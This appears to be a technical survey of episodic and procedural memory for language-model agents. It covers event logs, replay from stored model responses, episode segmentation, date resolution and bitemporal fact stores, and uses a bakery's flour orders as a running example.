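# Episodic and procedural memory for language agents: event logs, timelines and consistency across sessions

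## What a language agent needs to remember, and why

A language agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. The model reads a description of the situation, chooses an action such as searching a file or sending an order, receives the result, and chooses again. An agent's memory is information that outlasts one run and can affect a later one. The model itself retains only what training fixed in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Software around the model has to save anything else and later add it to the model's input. That software takes much of its vocabulary from the psychology of human memory and most of its components from databases and search engines.

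### Why the model keeps nothing

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability $P(w_i \mid w_{<i})$ to each possible next token $w_i$, given all the tokens before it. A token is a word or a piece of one. A program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The calculation uses only the supplied text and the model's weights, which stay fixed in ordinary use. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes such models as stateless, meaning that they keep no information from one call to the next. A model computes intermediate results during a request, but these typically vanish when the request ends (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half*). A chatbot can refer back to the start of a conversation because the program behind it sends the transcript again with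 each new message.

The transcript has to fit into the context window, the limited amount of text a model can read in one call. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Always-On Agents* that a large window can hold an entire codebase or a year of chat history, but a model with a large window is still stateless. The window empties when the call ends, and something outside the model must decide what goes into the next call. A session is one continuous run of an agent, often many calls long, after which the program clears the context.

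A bakery might use an agent to order its flour. On a Friday morning, a timer starts a session. The program converts new input, such as the date and a message from the owner, into text and adds it to the agent's standing instructions to make a prompt. The model replies with text, which the program parses into an action, in this case a call to a mill's ordering site for 20 kg of flour. The program carries out the call, and the site returns a confirmation number, which becomes the next observation. The loop repeats until the model's output marks the job as finished. The sequence of observations, actions and results from one attempt is called a trajectory.

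Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, write one turn of the loop as

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a_t \mid I, o_t, m_t), \qquad m_t = \mathrm{Retrieve}(M, o_t).$$

Here $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, which gives each possible action a probability. $I$ is the standing instructions, and $o_t$ is the latest observation. $M$ is the external store of records, and $m_t$ is the small part of it that the program fetches for this step. In practice, the prompt usually also includes the earlier steps of the same session. Information from earlier sessions can reach the model only through $m_t$, unless somebody edits the instructions.

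### The bakery's question

The facts of the bakery's case, all in 2026, are these:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 3 March | The owner tells the agent to buy 20 kg of flour from Mill A every Friday. |
| Tuesday 10 March | Mill A raises its price. The agent does not hear of it. |
| Tuesday 17 March | The agent learns that Mill A is closing, that it must buy from Mill B from 24 March, and that Mill A's price had already risen on 10 March. |
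| Friday 20 March | The weekly order goes to Mill A, since the change has not yet taken effect. |
| Tuesday 24 March | The instruction to use Mill B takes effect. |
| Wednesday 8 April | The owner asks who supplied the order of 20 March, and whom to order from now. |

The right answers are Mill A and Mill B, but an agent without memory could give them only by luck. On 8 April its prompt contains a general instruction to order flour for a bakery and the owner's question; $M$ is empty and neither mill is named. A well-behaved model replies that it has no record of the order and does not know the current supplier, while a worse one makes up a plausible mill. The trouble would have started by the first Friday, 6 March, because the owner's instruction of 3 March was lost when that session ended.

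Two simple fixes also fail. If the designer permanently adds the owner's first instruction to the standing instructions, the agent answers "Mill A" to both questions and is wrong about the present. If the program stores only the current supplier and overwrites it on 17 March, the agent answers "Mill B" to both, which is wrong about the past, and may also send the 20 March order to the wrong mill. To answer both questions correctly, the agent needs a dated history as well as a record of the current state.

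A system that keeps both has to find the right record among thousands. Many systems use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, produced by a model trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Each list gives the coordinates of a point in a space with many dimensions. The program computes an embedding for every stored record and another for the incoming question, looks for the stored points nearest to the question's point, and copies their texts into the prompt. For large stores, it uses an approximate search to avoid comparing the question with every record.

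Nearness in that space measures how similar records are in topic, not whether they are still true. "Buy flour from Mill A every Friday" and "buy from Mill B from 24 March" both lie close to "whom do I order from now?". Luo and colleagues describe this as a general hazard of changing environments, where outdated knowledge often fails without any visible sign because it remains relevant in meaning after it has become false.

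### Four kinds of memory

Designers usually sort what an agent holds into four kinds, and Sumers and colleagues give the definitions that most later work starts from.

Working memory is the information the agent is using in the current step. On 8 April, it consists of the date, the owner's question and any records the program has fetched. It includes slightly more than the context window does, because the program can keep variables between calls and put only some of them in the prompt.

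Episodic memory holds records of particular events, with their time and circumstances, such as "On Friday 20 March the agent ordered 20 kg from Mill A". Semantic memory holds facts detached from when and how the agent learned them, such as "the bakery's flour supplier is Mill B". The same event can add to both. The message of 17 March, for example, was a dated event that also changed what the agent should take to be true.

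Procedural memory is knowledge of how to do something, such as placing an order by checking the stock, opening the mill's site, submitting the order and waiting for a confirmation. It is stored partly in the model's weights and partly in code or written instructions. An agent can start with no episodes or facts, but it cannot run unless its designer supplies some procedures. Sumers and colleagues consider writing to procedural memory significantly riskier than writing to the other stores, because a bad entry can introduce a bug or let the agent subvert its designers' intentions. A faulty ordering routine also runs every Friday, whereas a mistaken fact about Mill A's price may spoil only one decision.

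### From Tulving to Soar to CoALA

The psychologist Endel Tulving proposed the distinction between episodic and semantic memory in a 1972 book chapter. At a conference in Pittsburgh the year before, several speakers had used "semantic memory" to mean the knowledge people need to understand language. This seemed to him different from the kind of memory psychologists had been testing since the 1880s, and he wanted a name for that kind. He recalled in 1987 that "event memory" was already in use elsewhere, so he took "nonepisodic" from a philosophical book and dropped the prefix. He added that the distinction was "not at all original".

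In Tulving's 1972 account, episodic memory stores information about dated events and their relations in time and space. Semantic memory is organised knowledge of words, concepts and rules, with no record of how a person learned them. Renoult and Rugg, in *An historical perspective on Endel Tulving's episodic-semantic distinction*, trace how Tulving later widened semantic memory from language to knowledge of the world in general. By 1983 he also contrasted both kinds with procedural memory. Unlike a skill, what a person remembers or knows can be true or false and can be learned from a single exposure.

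Computer scientists adopted the scheme in Soar, a software framework for building general-purpose agents that dates from the early 1980s. For about 25 years, Soar stored all its long-term knowledge as if-then rules, a form of procedural memory. In *Extending the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, Laird (2008) describes the addition of separate semantic and episodic memories, and says that imagining an amnesiac's life is enough to see why episodic memory matters. Nuxoll and Laird (2007) had already built a working episodic memory and set out criteria for judging others in *Extending Cognitive Architecture with Episodic Memory*.

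Soar's episodic memory automatically saves a snapshot of the agent's current situation at the end of every decision, storing only what has changed since the last one. To recall an episode, the agent uses rules to build a cue, a partial description of a situation. Soar finds the best match, with a bias towards recent snapshots, and copies it into working memory. The agent can then step to the snapshot before or after, and so replay an experience in order. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, lists reconstructing and debugging a past course of action among the uses of this memory, but notes that retrieving old episodes gradually takes more computation as episodes pile up. Soar has no automatic way of learning facts, however, so an agent has to store each one deliberately.

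Sumers and colleagues applied this structure to language models in a framework called CoALA. They treat the model as a probabilistic stand-in for Soar's hand-written rules, since it extends a text depending on what the text already contains, much as a rule changes working memory when its conditions match. An agent in CoALA can act on the outside world, or it can act on its own memory in three ways: retrieval copies from long-term memory into working memory, reasoning uses the model to rework what is in working memory, and learning writes to long-term memory. Sumers and colleagues classified five well-known agents from 2022 and 2023 and found that three had no long-term memory. The game-playing agent Voyager had only procedural memory, and the simulated townspeople known as generative agents had episodic and semantic memory.

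CoALA names the kinds of memory but doesn't specify how each should change over time. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) criticises the framework for putting facts and experiences together under long-term memory, with no difference in how they are updated or how they decay. It proposes that newer evidence should replace a fact, while an experience should fade unless it has become a lasting pattern of behaviour. The rule for facts suits the bakery well, but the rule for experiences doesn't, because the order of 20 March is a one-off experience from which no pattern follows, and the owner wants the agent to recall it 19 days later.

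### Where the human comparison stops helping

The comparison with human memory is useful for sorting records but of limited use as a guide to building the store. *Episodic Memory* (Tulving, 2002) describes the essence of episodic memory as a combination of the self, a felt sense of time, and the awareness of re-living one's own past. An agent can answer its owner from a file of timestamped entries without any of these. Engineers use "episodic memory" in a sense close to the earlier definition, from 1972, and their use of the term doesn't establish whether an agent has experiences.

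Renoult and Rugg report that researchers now see human episodic memory as constructive, meaning that people tend to keep the gist of an event, and that the cue and their state of mind at recall shape what they remember. A purchase record that worked this way would be useless to the bakery. An agent should also keep the source of each fact, which Tulving said semantic memory loses. If the stored fact "the supplier is Mill B" is no longer linked to the message of 17 March, nobody can check it when the owner doubts it.

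Ding and colleagues add that Soar's design kept its kinds of memory separate, whereas a typical language agent keeps skills, facts and events as text in one store and tells them apart by a tag. Nothing in the software prevents a procedural lesson from silently overwriting a fact. They also observe that humans cannot undo forgetting. Software can keep the old version of a record, so a designer who imitates human forgetting too closely gives up that advantage and gains nothing.

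### What the records are for

The most obvious use of memory is to continue earlier work. An agent starting a session on Friday 27 March has to check whether this week's flour order has already gone out, or it may order again and leave the bakery with 40 kg. Huang and colleagues describe working without memory as a sequence of isolated one-shot tasks, each leaving the agent unchanged.

Commitments require the agent to remember more, because they concern the future. The agent accepted the switch to Mill B on 17 March, but the switch took effect on a day with no order due and first mattered on the 27th. Between the 17th and the 27th, one order had to go to the old mill, so the record must include the condition as well as the promise. *Analogical Concept Memory for Architectures Implementing the Common Model of Cognition* (2022) lists tracking progress on long-term goals among the uses of episodic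 memory for a Soar agent, along with predicting the outcome of a possible action and referring back to experiences shared with a collaborator.

To learn from its attempts, an agent needs records of its failures as well as its successes. Sumers and colleagues cite Reflexion, an agent that reviews its failed attempts at household tasks and stores conclusions such as "there is no dishwasher in kitchen" for the next try. Without that note, the agent would search for the dishwasher again.

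Finally, people need to check what happened. Suppose the owner finds that flour cost more than expected on 13 March and asks why the agent said nothing. The price had gone up on 10 March, but the agent didn't learn of it until 17 March. If the store holds only the date of the rise, the agent looks negligent. Ding and colleagues call the duty involved temporal accountability: a system whose stored state has consequences should be able to record what it knew, when it knew it and why it acted, and to identify and repair any record that later proves bad.

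Memory creates risks that an agent avoids by starting each session without it. A stale record can override fresh evidence, and a false entry planted in one session can cause harm months later. Ding and colleagues grant that an agent that resets is safe in a narrow sense, though useless for work that runs over weeks.

Building a memory that serves all these purposes follows a rough order. The program first records what the agent received and did, then attaches dates to events and facts so that 10 March and 17 March are not confused. It has to retrieve the few records relevant to the question and manage the context they go into, which systems such as MemGPT do by moving text in and out of the context window. Between sessions it can consolidate many records into fewer, and it must correct those that are no longer true. It can also learn procedures from repeated runs. Writing and retrieval dominate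 the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded, but the yearly share that deals with forgetting, auditing or undoing stored state rose from 12% in 2023 to 46% in 2026. The last step is to test the memory by asking the agent the owner's two questions weeks after the events and comparing its answers with those of the same model given the whole history to read.

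## Recording events so that a run can be replayed

A program can tell the bakery's owner on 8 April who supplied the order of 20 March only if it recorded the order at the time. The record usually goes in an event log, which lists in order everything the agent received and did. The log is append-only, meaning that programs add entries at the end and never change existing ones. If the agent logs a wrong price, the correction goes in as a new entry and the wrong one stays. This rule conflicts with requests to delete personal data.

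### What an entry holds

ActiveGraph, an open-source system for running agents, gives every entry the same six fields, as Nakajima explains in *The Log is the Agent* (2026). In that format, the flour order of Friday 20 March might leave these four entries, among others:

```
{"id": "evt_0311", "type": "timer.fired", "actor": "scheduler",
 "caused_by": null, "timestamp": "2026-03-20T07:00:00",
 "payload": {"job": "weekly flour order"}}

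{"id": "evt_0313", "type": "llm.responded", "actor": "ordering_agent",
 "caused_by": "evt_0312", "timestamp": "2026-03-20T07:00:06",
 "payload": {"request_hash": "9c1e...", "action": "place_order",
             "mill": "Mill A", "kg": 20}}

{"id": "evt_0314", "type": "tool.requested", "actor": "ordering_agent",
 "caused_by": "evt_0313", "timestamp": "2026-03-20T07:00:06",
 "payload": {"tool": "place_order", "mill": "Mill A", "kg": 20}}

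{"id": "evt_0315", "type": "tool.responded", "actor": "ordering_site",
 "caused_by": "evt_0314", "timestamp": "2026-03-20T07:00:08",
 "payload": {"confirmation": "A-5521"}}
```

An entry's identifier lets other entries refer to it. The type gives the kind of event, so that a program can select every order, for example. The actor is the person or component that produced the event. The payload holds the content, and its structure varies with the type. The timestamp records when the entry was logged, which can be later than the fact it reports. For example, Mill A's price rise of 10 March first appears in the payload of an entry stamped 17 March.

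The "caused_by" field holds the identifier of the event that triggered this one. Following these links back from the confirmation leads through the order, the model's reply and the request to the model, and ends at the timer. The chain does not include the owner's instruction of 3 March, which is why the flour came from Mill A. That instruction is in entry 0312, omitted above, which holds the full prompt, including the stored records the program had fetched for the model. If a log leaves out the prompts, a reader can see what the agent did but often can't tell why it did it.

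### Computing the present from the log

ActiveGraph takes its treatment of state from database practice, where programmers call it event sourcing. A program never edits the current state directly. It computes the state by running through the log from the first entry:

$$S_0 = \text{empty}, \qquad S_n = f(S_{n-1}, e_n).$$

Here $e_n$ is the $n$th event, $S_n$ is the state after it, and $f$ is a rule that always gives the same result for the same inputs. A bank can calculate a balance from a list of transactions in this way.

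For the bakery, $f$ might keep track of the current supplier, any supplier change that is due, and a list of orders. After the 3 March entry, the supplier is Mill A. After the 17 March entry, the supplier is still Mill A, but a switch to Mill B is due on the 24th. After the 20 March entry, the list contains one more order to Mill A.

A developer can recover any earlier state by stopping the replay early. To answer the owner's question about the price on 13 March, the developer can replay the log up to that morning and see that the resulting state contains no price rise. Event sourcing also lets the developer change $f$ later. If the owner decides in April to track the average price per kilogram, a new rule can compute it from the old entries, provided that they include the prices.

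### Why a model call cannot simply be rerun

This method depends on every step giving the same result each time, and a call to a language model doesn't. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent with four possible next tokens: look up the order (probability 0.64), escalate the case (0.20), ask a question (0.14) or refuse the request (0.02). A program that samples from these probabilities will escalate the case in about one run in five. The different token then changes the tool call, its result and the prompt for every later step.

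Developers can set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of token, to zero, so that the program always takes the most probable one. The text can still vary because a computer rounds after each addition, so the order in which it adds numbers affects the last digits. Servers process several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch influences that order. If two tokens have almost equal scores, the rounding can decide between them, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) explains. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) identifies varying batch sizes as the largest source of this variation and presents a serving mode designed to remove it. Sending requests one at a time does not fully solve the problem. In the experiments of *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026), outputs could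 still change when the server reused saved computation for the beginning of a prompt, but they were identical across runs when that reuse was turned off.

Over a long task these differences add up. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran 656 combinations of task, strategy and model three times each, at temperature zero with identical settings. In 25.3% of the combinations, some runs succeeded and others failed. This figure overstates the model's share of the variation, because tools and file timing also contribute. But anyone who tries to reconstruct a run by repeating it faces all of these sources.

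Fixing the random seed, the number from which a program generates its "random" choices, helps reproduce a run only in the software that the developer controls. *SenWorld* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator of people using smartphones in which a seed determines every random choice. The paper notes that the seed does not control an outside model's version, sampling or retries. A run that involves such a model is fully reproducible only if the program also records the model's responses and settings, and replays them.

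### Replay from stored responses

During the original run, ActiveGraph logs each model response under a hash of the request that produced it. A hash is a short string computed from a longer text, and practically any change to the text produces a different string. The hash covers the whole request, which consists of the standing instructions, the messages, the model's name, the tool definitions and the required output format. For a tool call, it covers the tool's name and arguments. On replay, the agent's code builds the same request again, and ActiveGraph computes the same hash, finds the stored response and returns it without contacting the model.

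The bakery's agent checks the flour stock every Friday with an identical call and gets a different answer each time. These calls all have the same hash, so a replay also needs each call's position in the log to return the right answer.

The code around the model must also be deterministic. Under Nakajima's contract, the code may read the clock, draw random numbers or contact the outside world only through functions that ActiveGraph logs. Nothing enforces this contract while the agent runs, and whether a violation is detected later depends on the mode of replay.

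ActiveGraph loads runs with permissive replay by default. This mode accepts the recorded events as they are and answers a request from the log if the request's hash is there. If a developer has edited a prompt, the hash no longer matches, so ActiveGraph makes a fresh call and logs the response in the new run. Strict replay executes the agent's code again, compares each event with the recorded one, and stops with an error at the first difference. Permissive replay is suited to resuming work, and strict replay to testing whether the log is complete. A successful strict replay proves that the code does the same thing again when it receives the recorded responses. Nakajima calls this a proof that the run is reproducible, though the model might answer differently if called again.

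The paper's worked example is investment research on three companies. The agent makes 103 model calls and 48 tool calls, writes three memos, and produces a log of 671 events. A reader can trace a statement about one company's revenue to its source document and to the model request that generated the statement. Two runs of the example produce byte-identical logs, but both use model and tool responses prepared in advance. The example therefore shows that the record-keeping works but doesn't test how reliable replay is for an agent in daily use. Nakajima claims no gain in task accuracy.

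### Forking a run

Stored responses also reduce the work of testing how a run would have gone if something had been different. A fork is a second run that begins partway through an earlier one. To create one, ActiveGraph copies the events up to the chosen point, rebuilds the state from them, and lets the agent continue live with its own log.

Suppose a developer wants to change one setting at step 150 of a 200-step run. Starting again from the beginning means paying for all 200 steps, and the first 149 may turn out differently, which would confuse the comparison. A fork reuses the original 149 steps without new model calls, so the developer pays only for steps 150 to 200, about a quarter of the run. ActiveGraph then lists the differences between the two outcomes. The newly run steps can still vary by chance, so a single fork cannot show that the setting caused the difference. A careful developer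 would fork several times with the change and several times without it.

In the bakery example, a developer might fork the run just before the 13 March order and add an instruction to compare prices first, to see whether the agent would have caught Mill A's price increase. From then on the agent is live, so it would see today's prices and send the mill a real order unless the developer connects it to a mock ordering site with March's prices.

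### OpenHands, ESAA and L3M

OpenHands, a widely used open-source coding agent, uses its log mainly to resume interrupted work. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes how it keeps settings and status in one file, which it overwrites at each change, and saves each event in its own small file. To resume, the software loads the settings, replays the events and continues from the last one it processed. When the history becomes too long for the model, OpenHands replaces part of it with a summary in the prompt and logs the summary as another event, so the log still contains the full record.

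Wang and colleagues measured the cost of all this by putting 39,870 events from 433 coding sessions through the storage code:

| Measure | Median | Longest session (358 events) |
|---|---|---|
| Saving one event | 0.20 ms | – |
| Replaying the log to rebuild the state | 4.1 ms | 18.9 ms |
| Recovering from a crash | 7.4 ms | 32.1 ms |
| Storage per session | 380 KB | 3.4 MB |

The reported crash recovery time for the redesigned OpenHands is under 20 ms even for the longest session, but that matches the time for replay alone, and recovery also includes a search for actions that never received a result. Both replay and full recovery take negligible time compared with a model call, which typically takes 1 to 30 seconds. In a 15-day trial, the redesigned version also had 61% fewer failures caused by the system itself than the old version. This is weak evidence for event logs, because the failures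 that disappeared came largely from network traffic between components that the new version runs together.

In *ESAA* (dos Santos Filho, 2026), coding agents cannot edit files. An agent submits a proposed change in a fixed format, and an ordinary program checks, applies and logs it, then recomputes the project's state. To verify the result, the program replays the log from the beginning and compares a hash of the computed state with the stored one. A mismatch means that the project's recorded state differs from the state the log produces. The design passed this check on a small website, with 9 tasks and 49 events, and on a clinical dashboard with 31 of its 50 tasks done, where four agents had produced 86 events in about 15 hours. Dos Santos Filho concludes that the approach is feasible and claims no improvement on any benchmark.

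*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Amazon researchers in which the log is an agent's only memory of its sessions. Before each model call, the software recomputes the conversation from the log, leaving out anything the agent has rewound and replacing older stretches with summaries. Rewinding adds an entry to the log and erases nothing. The system also records an intended action before starting it, so that after a crash the next process can tell what was under way. The record has a small gap because the software adds notes to each request, suited to the model that will read it, without logging them, so the log alone cannot reproduce a request exactly. The tests on command-line tasks measured the downsides of restricting an agent's tools and reviewing its actions, which has no bearing on the log.

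### Deciding what to log

A designer has to decide early whether the log is the source of truth or a by-product. In ActiveGraph and L3M, the agent's state is derived from the log, so a missing entry leaves the state incomplete, and somebody is likely to notice. A log kept separately from the state can have gaps for months without affecting the agent, but it is easier to add to existing software and may be enough for debugging. *Agentao* (2026) describes a system with this kind of separate log, which uses its event timeline to reconstruct and test runs and saves sessions separately.

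*Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) had such gaps in its logs. They recorded the names of the tools an agent used but not always the arguments and results, and the software had rewritten some logs with empty results. Because of this, nobody could check afterwards whether the evidence supported the agent's decisions. The software also filled in a default when it failed to find a valid decision in the model's text, and the log doesn't show which decisions were defaults.

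How finely to log is partly a matter of taste. Dos Santos Filho began with 15 types of event but used only 5 in the larger project, arguing that steps such as writing a file can be inferred from the completion of a task. The 86 events take up only about 15 KB. But an inferred step is an assumption, and if a file write silently failed, the shorter log would look the same. *Agentao* requires more detail, with an entry for the permission decision on every attempted tool call, plus a start and an end for every call that goes ahead. Hydari and Iqbal recommend preserving the assembled prompt, the retrieved records, the list of tools and the policies in force. For an agent that orders flour once a week, the extra space hardly matters, so there is little reason to leave anything out.

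### How replay fails

Replay restores the agent's state but not the outside world, so the most damaging gap in a log is an effect on the world that the log does not cover. AgentRewind lets a coding agent return to an earlier point in its task by restoring both the conversation and the files, though it cannot undo network requests. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the agent completed 87.8% of 82 engineering tasks. When Zhuang and colleagues restored only the conversation, the rate fell to 43.9%, below the 62.2% of an agent that could not go back at all.

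In the bakery example, this problem arises if a crash happens after the order is sent but before the confirmation is logged. The log then has a "tool.requested" entry with no matching response. If the agent tries again, it may order twice. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that their log alone cannot solve this, and that the outside service has to reconcile the two records or tolerate a repeated request. It would be enough for the agent to log an order number before sending it, and for the mill's site to recognise that number the second time.

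Reading the clock causes a failure that is harder to notice. If the ordering code reads today's date from the computer's clock, a replay on 8 April gets 8 April, and the code selects Mill B for an order that went to Mill A. Strict replay stops at this mistake, but permissive replay continues. Taking the date from the timestamp of the event that started the session prevents the problem.

A developer can tell that a prompt has changed when a replay that should be free starts making paid model calls. A changed model can be harder to detect. The recorded part of a run still replays after the provider has updated or withdrawn the model, but the live part of a fork then runs on a different model, so comparing it with the original run shows the combined effect of the developer's change and the provider's.

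Finally, longer logs take more time to replay and more space to store. Nakajima notes that ActiveGraph cannot yet start a replay partway, so it replays even a million-event run in full. At the rate of OpenHands' longest session, a million events would take just under a minute to replay and occupy about 9.5 GB. That would be acceptable for an audit, but not for an agent that restarts every few minutes. The standard solution is to start the replay from a snapshot, which is a saved copy of the state. SenWorld saves a complete snapshot after every accepted event, which takes more space but lets Zhou and colleagues check any replayed state against a saved one. Log entries also outlast the software that wrote them, so a new release has to be able to read the old format or convert it.

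### Replaying a run and showing it as an example

Replay restores a state without needing a model to read anything. A program can also copy a record of a past run into the prompt for a new model call, as an example or a warning. The model may then follow the record, adapt it or ignore it.

Zhuang and colleagues compared the two uses. When the agent started each new attempt with its original files and a written account of its earlier failures, success with GPT-5.4 rose from 62.2% to 78.0%. AgentRewind, which restored an exact earlier state and added a note about the abandoned attempt, reached 87.8%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, another set of tasks, starting over with written accounts did worse than carrying on, at 70.8% against 78.7%, while AgentRewind reached 83.1%. Without the note, AgentRewind's success on the first set of tasks dropped to 51.2%, since an agent that doesn't know what went wrong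 is liable to do the same thing again. Each attempt took place within a single task, so the results don't show how useful a record is weeks later.

For the bakery, confusing the two could send an order to the wrong mill. A replay of 20 March should end with an order to Mill A. But if a program copies the same entries into the prompt on 27 March as an example of how to buy flour, the example shows a successful order from a mill that the bakery no longer uses. To use the example safely, the program would need the episode's start and end points in the log and the date until which its contents were true.

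## Turning a log into dated episodes and a timeline

An event log is enough to rebuild an agent's state, but it is awkward to search. The flour order of 20 March takes up several entries, and nothing marks where it starts or ends. A program therefore groups the entries into episodes, stretches of the log that it treats as single events, and works out when each event happened. A language model usually does part of this work, so the timeline can contain mistakes that aren't in the log.

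### Where an episode ends

The easiest way to divide a log into episodes is by session. This works for the bakery's Friday session, which is mostly about one thing. In a longer session the owner might discuss flour and then a broken oven, and a search for either would return both. Dividing by session also splits events that continue past the end of one. The change of mills, for example, began with the message of 17 March and first affected an order on the 27th.

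Cutting the log by size, say every ten messages, needs no model and gives episodes of similar length. But a cut can separate a question from its answer, so that an episode opens with "Yes, do that" and doesn't show what the owner approved.

An agent that works through tasks can split its log into episodes at task boundaries. For an agent that places a bakery's orders, an episode starts when a timer triggers an order and ends when the mill confirms it. This keeps each action with its result, but it leaves out messages that arrive between tasks, such as the one that explains why the bakery changed mills.

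The last option is to have a model read the messages and start a new episode where the topic changes. This keeps related exchanges together, but each decision requires a model call, and a conversation that moves off the topic of flour and later returns to it produces two episodes about flour.

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *EverMemOS*, compared several of these methods on LoCoMo, a set of ten very long artificial conversations with 1,540 answerable questions. They kept the rest of the memory system fixed and measured the percentage of correct answers from two models:

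| How the program cuts | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Every 10 messages | 88.1 | 81.0 |
| Every 512 tokens | 87.6 | 80.7 |
| Every 1,024 tokens | 84.5 | 75.2 |
| At the true session boundaries | 87.7 | 80.6 |
| At topic changes found by GPT-4.1-mini | 89.2 | 83.1 |
| At topic changes found by Qwen3-4B | 89.8 | 82.7 |

Splitting at topic changes worked best, but with GPT-4.1-mini answering, it beat ten-message blocks by only 17 to 27 questions. Large blocks of 1,024 tokens did clearly worse. A designer who wants to avoid the extra model calls therefore loses little by using small blocks. The test didn't try splitting at task boundaries, which matter more for an agent that places orders than for two people chatting.

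### How EverOS forms an episode

EverOS is memory software from EverMind AI, and EverMemOS is its earlier published design. *Raven* (EverMind AI, 2026) describes how a system of cooperating agents uses EverOS. The software collects incoming messages in a buffer, along with their senders, timestamps and any tool calls. A model looks at a sliding window of messages and closes a segment when the topic changes. Later messages stay in the buffer until the next topic change or until the program flushes it. Raven flushes the buffer after completed turns, so episode boundaries also depend on where turns end.

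From each segment, EverOS then derives a record called a MemCell, which has four parts. For the message of 17 March, it might look like this:

```
Narrative:  On 17 March 2026 the bakery's agent learned that Mill A
            is closing, that flour orders must go to Mill B from
            24 March, and that Mill A had raised its price on 10 March.
Facts:      Mill A is closing.
            Flour orders go to Mill B from 24 March 2026.
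            Mill A raised its price on 10 March 2026.
Foresight:  The next order still goes to Mill A. [17 to 23 March]
Metadata:   time, session, owner of the record, source segment
```

The narrative is a rewritten account in the third person that replaces pronouns with names and removes repetition. The model splits it into facts that a search can match individually, and each fact links back to its narrative. A detail missing from the narrative is therefore likely to be missing from the facts too.

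Foresight covers plans and temporary conditions, each with an estimated period of validity. A program can compare that period with today's date and leave out whatever has expired. The line about Mill A would reach the agent's prompt on 20 March but not on 8 April, so the answer to the owner's question would then have to come from the episode of the order itself. Hu and colleagues illustrate foresight with examples but ran their question-answering tests on episodes alone, so the scores don't show whether foresight helps.

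### Resolving "next Friday"

Suppose the message of Tuesday 17 March had mentioned a delivery "next Friday". Some people would take that to mean 20 March and others 27 March. If the program stored the phrase unchanged, a model reading it on 8 April might place the delivery in mid-April.

Programs therefore convert relative dates to calendar dates when they store a record, counting from the date of the message. In an example from Zep's *Facts*, a documentation page for a commercial memory service, someone writes on 15 May 2025 that Bob started working at Acme one week ago, and Zep dates the job from 8 May. The count has to start from the date the message was written. If a developer imports an email from 2020 and uses the import date instead, every "last week" in it is dated years too late.

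Converting a relative date to a calendar date can hide a wrong guess, because a stored "20 March" looks as certain as any other date. Shu, Jonnalagedda and colleagues (2026), in *REMem*, tell the model to keep the original phrase and add the date in brackets, as in "last Monday (15 January 2024)", so readers can see how the model got the date. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) describes a system called TReMu, in which the model writes Python code to do the date arithmetic. This prevents mistakes in counting days but doesn't settle which Friday the writer meant.

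Vague dates cause a similar problem. The published extraction prompt for *Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) tells the model to write a bare year as midnight on 1 January, so an event dated only "2023" sorts ahead of everything else that year. In *Time and Space*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) propose storing an interval that covers every date the source allows, here the whole of 2023, and leaving unknown start and end dates open. They have not yet built the part of their system that would use these intervals.

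### When a fact was true and when the agent learned it

Mill A's price rise took effect on 10 March, a week before the agent learned of it. A fact's valid time is the period when it holds in the world, and its recorded time is the period when the store contains it. Database designers call a store that tracks both times "bitemporal".

Suppose the agent noted Mill A's old price when it placed its first order on 6 March. A strict bitemporal store would now contain three rows:

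| Fact | True from | True until | In the store from | In the store until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mill A charges the old price | unknown | unknown | 6 March | 17 March |
| Mill A charges the old price | unknown | 10 March | 17 March | still there |
| Mill A charges the higher price | 10 March | unknown | 17 March | still there |

On 17 March, the program closed the first row's recorded time and added the other two. To find out what the store said on day $k$ about the state of the world on day $d$, a program selects the rows for which

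$$v_{\text{start}} \le d < v_{\text{end}} \quad\text{and}\quad r_{\text{start}} \le k < r_{\text{end}},$$

where $v$ stands for valid time and $r$ for recorded time, and an unknown date counts as no limit.

To find what the agent believed on 13 March, meaning what its store held then, we set both $d$ and $k$ to 13 March. Only the first row passes, so the answer is the old price. To find what was true that day, we keep $d$ at 13 March but set $k$ to 8 April, the day of the question. Only the third row passes, so the answer is the higher price. The agent overpaid because it had not yet learned of the price change.

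With one date per fact, a program can't tell these answers apart. Keeping only 10 March makes the agent look negligent, and keeping only 17 March makes it look as if the old price still applied on the 13th. Replaying the log up to 13 March would also recover the belief, but a program can answer both questions faster by looking them up in the table.

What the agent believed on 13 March is now fixed, but the answer about the true price may still change, for instance if the mill writes in May that the rise began on 12 March. Cheng and colleagues similarly point out that a fact with no end date is still true only as far as the system knows, and the world may already have changed.

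### REMem: gists, facts and a graph

REMem builds its memory in three steps. First, a model turns each message or session into gists, short sentences that each describe one event. A gist starts with the message's timestamp and includes the people, actions, quantities and places involved. One for the bakery might read "[20 March 2026, 7:00 am] The bakery's agent ordered 20 kg of flour from Mill A."

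Next, the model extracts facts, each with a subject, a predicate and an object. It attaches the message's date as a required "record_time" and adds either a single event date or start and end dates. The price rise would become (Mill A, raised, its flour price), with a record time of 17 March and an event date of 10 March. If two facts contradict each other, REMem keeps both.

The third step joins the gists and facts in a graph, a network of points and links. Each gist is a point, as is each subject and object of a fact. A dated link connects each fact's subject to its object. Other links connect each gist to the subjects and objects from the same passage, so a search can go from a fact back to a description of the event. REMem also links gists whose embeddings have a similarity of at least 0.8, which connects different descriptions of similar events.

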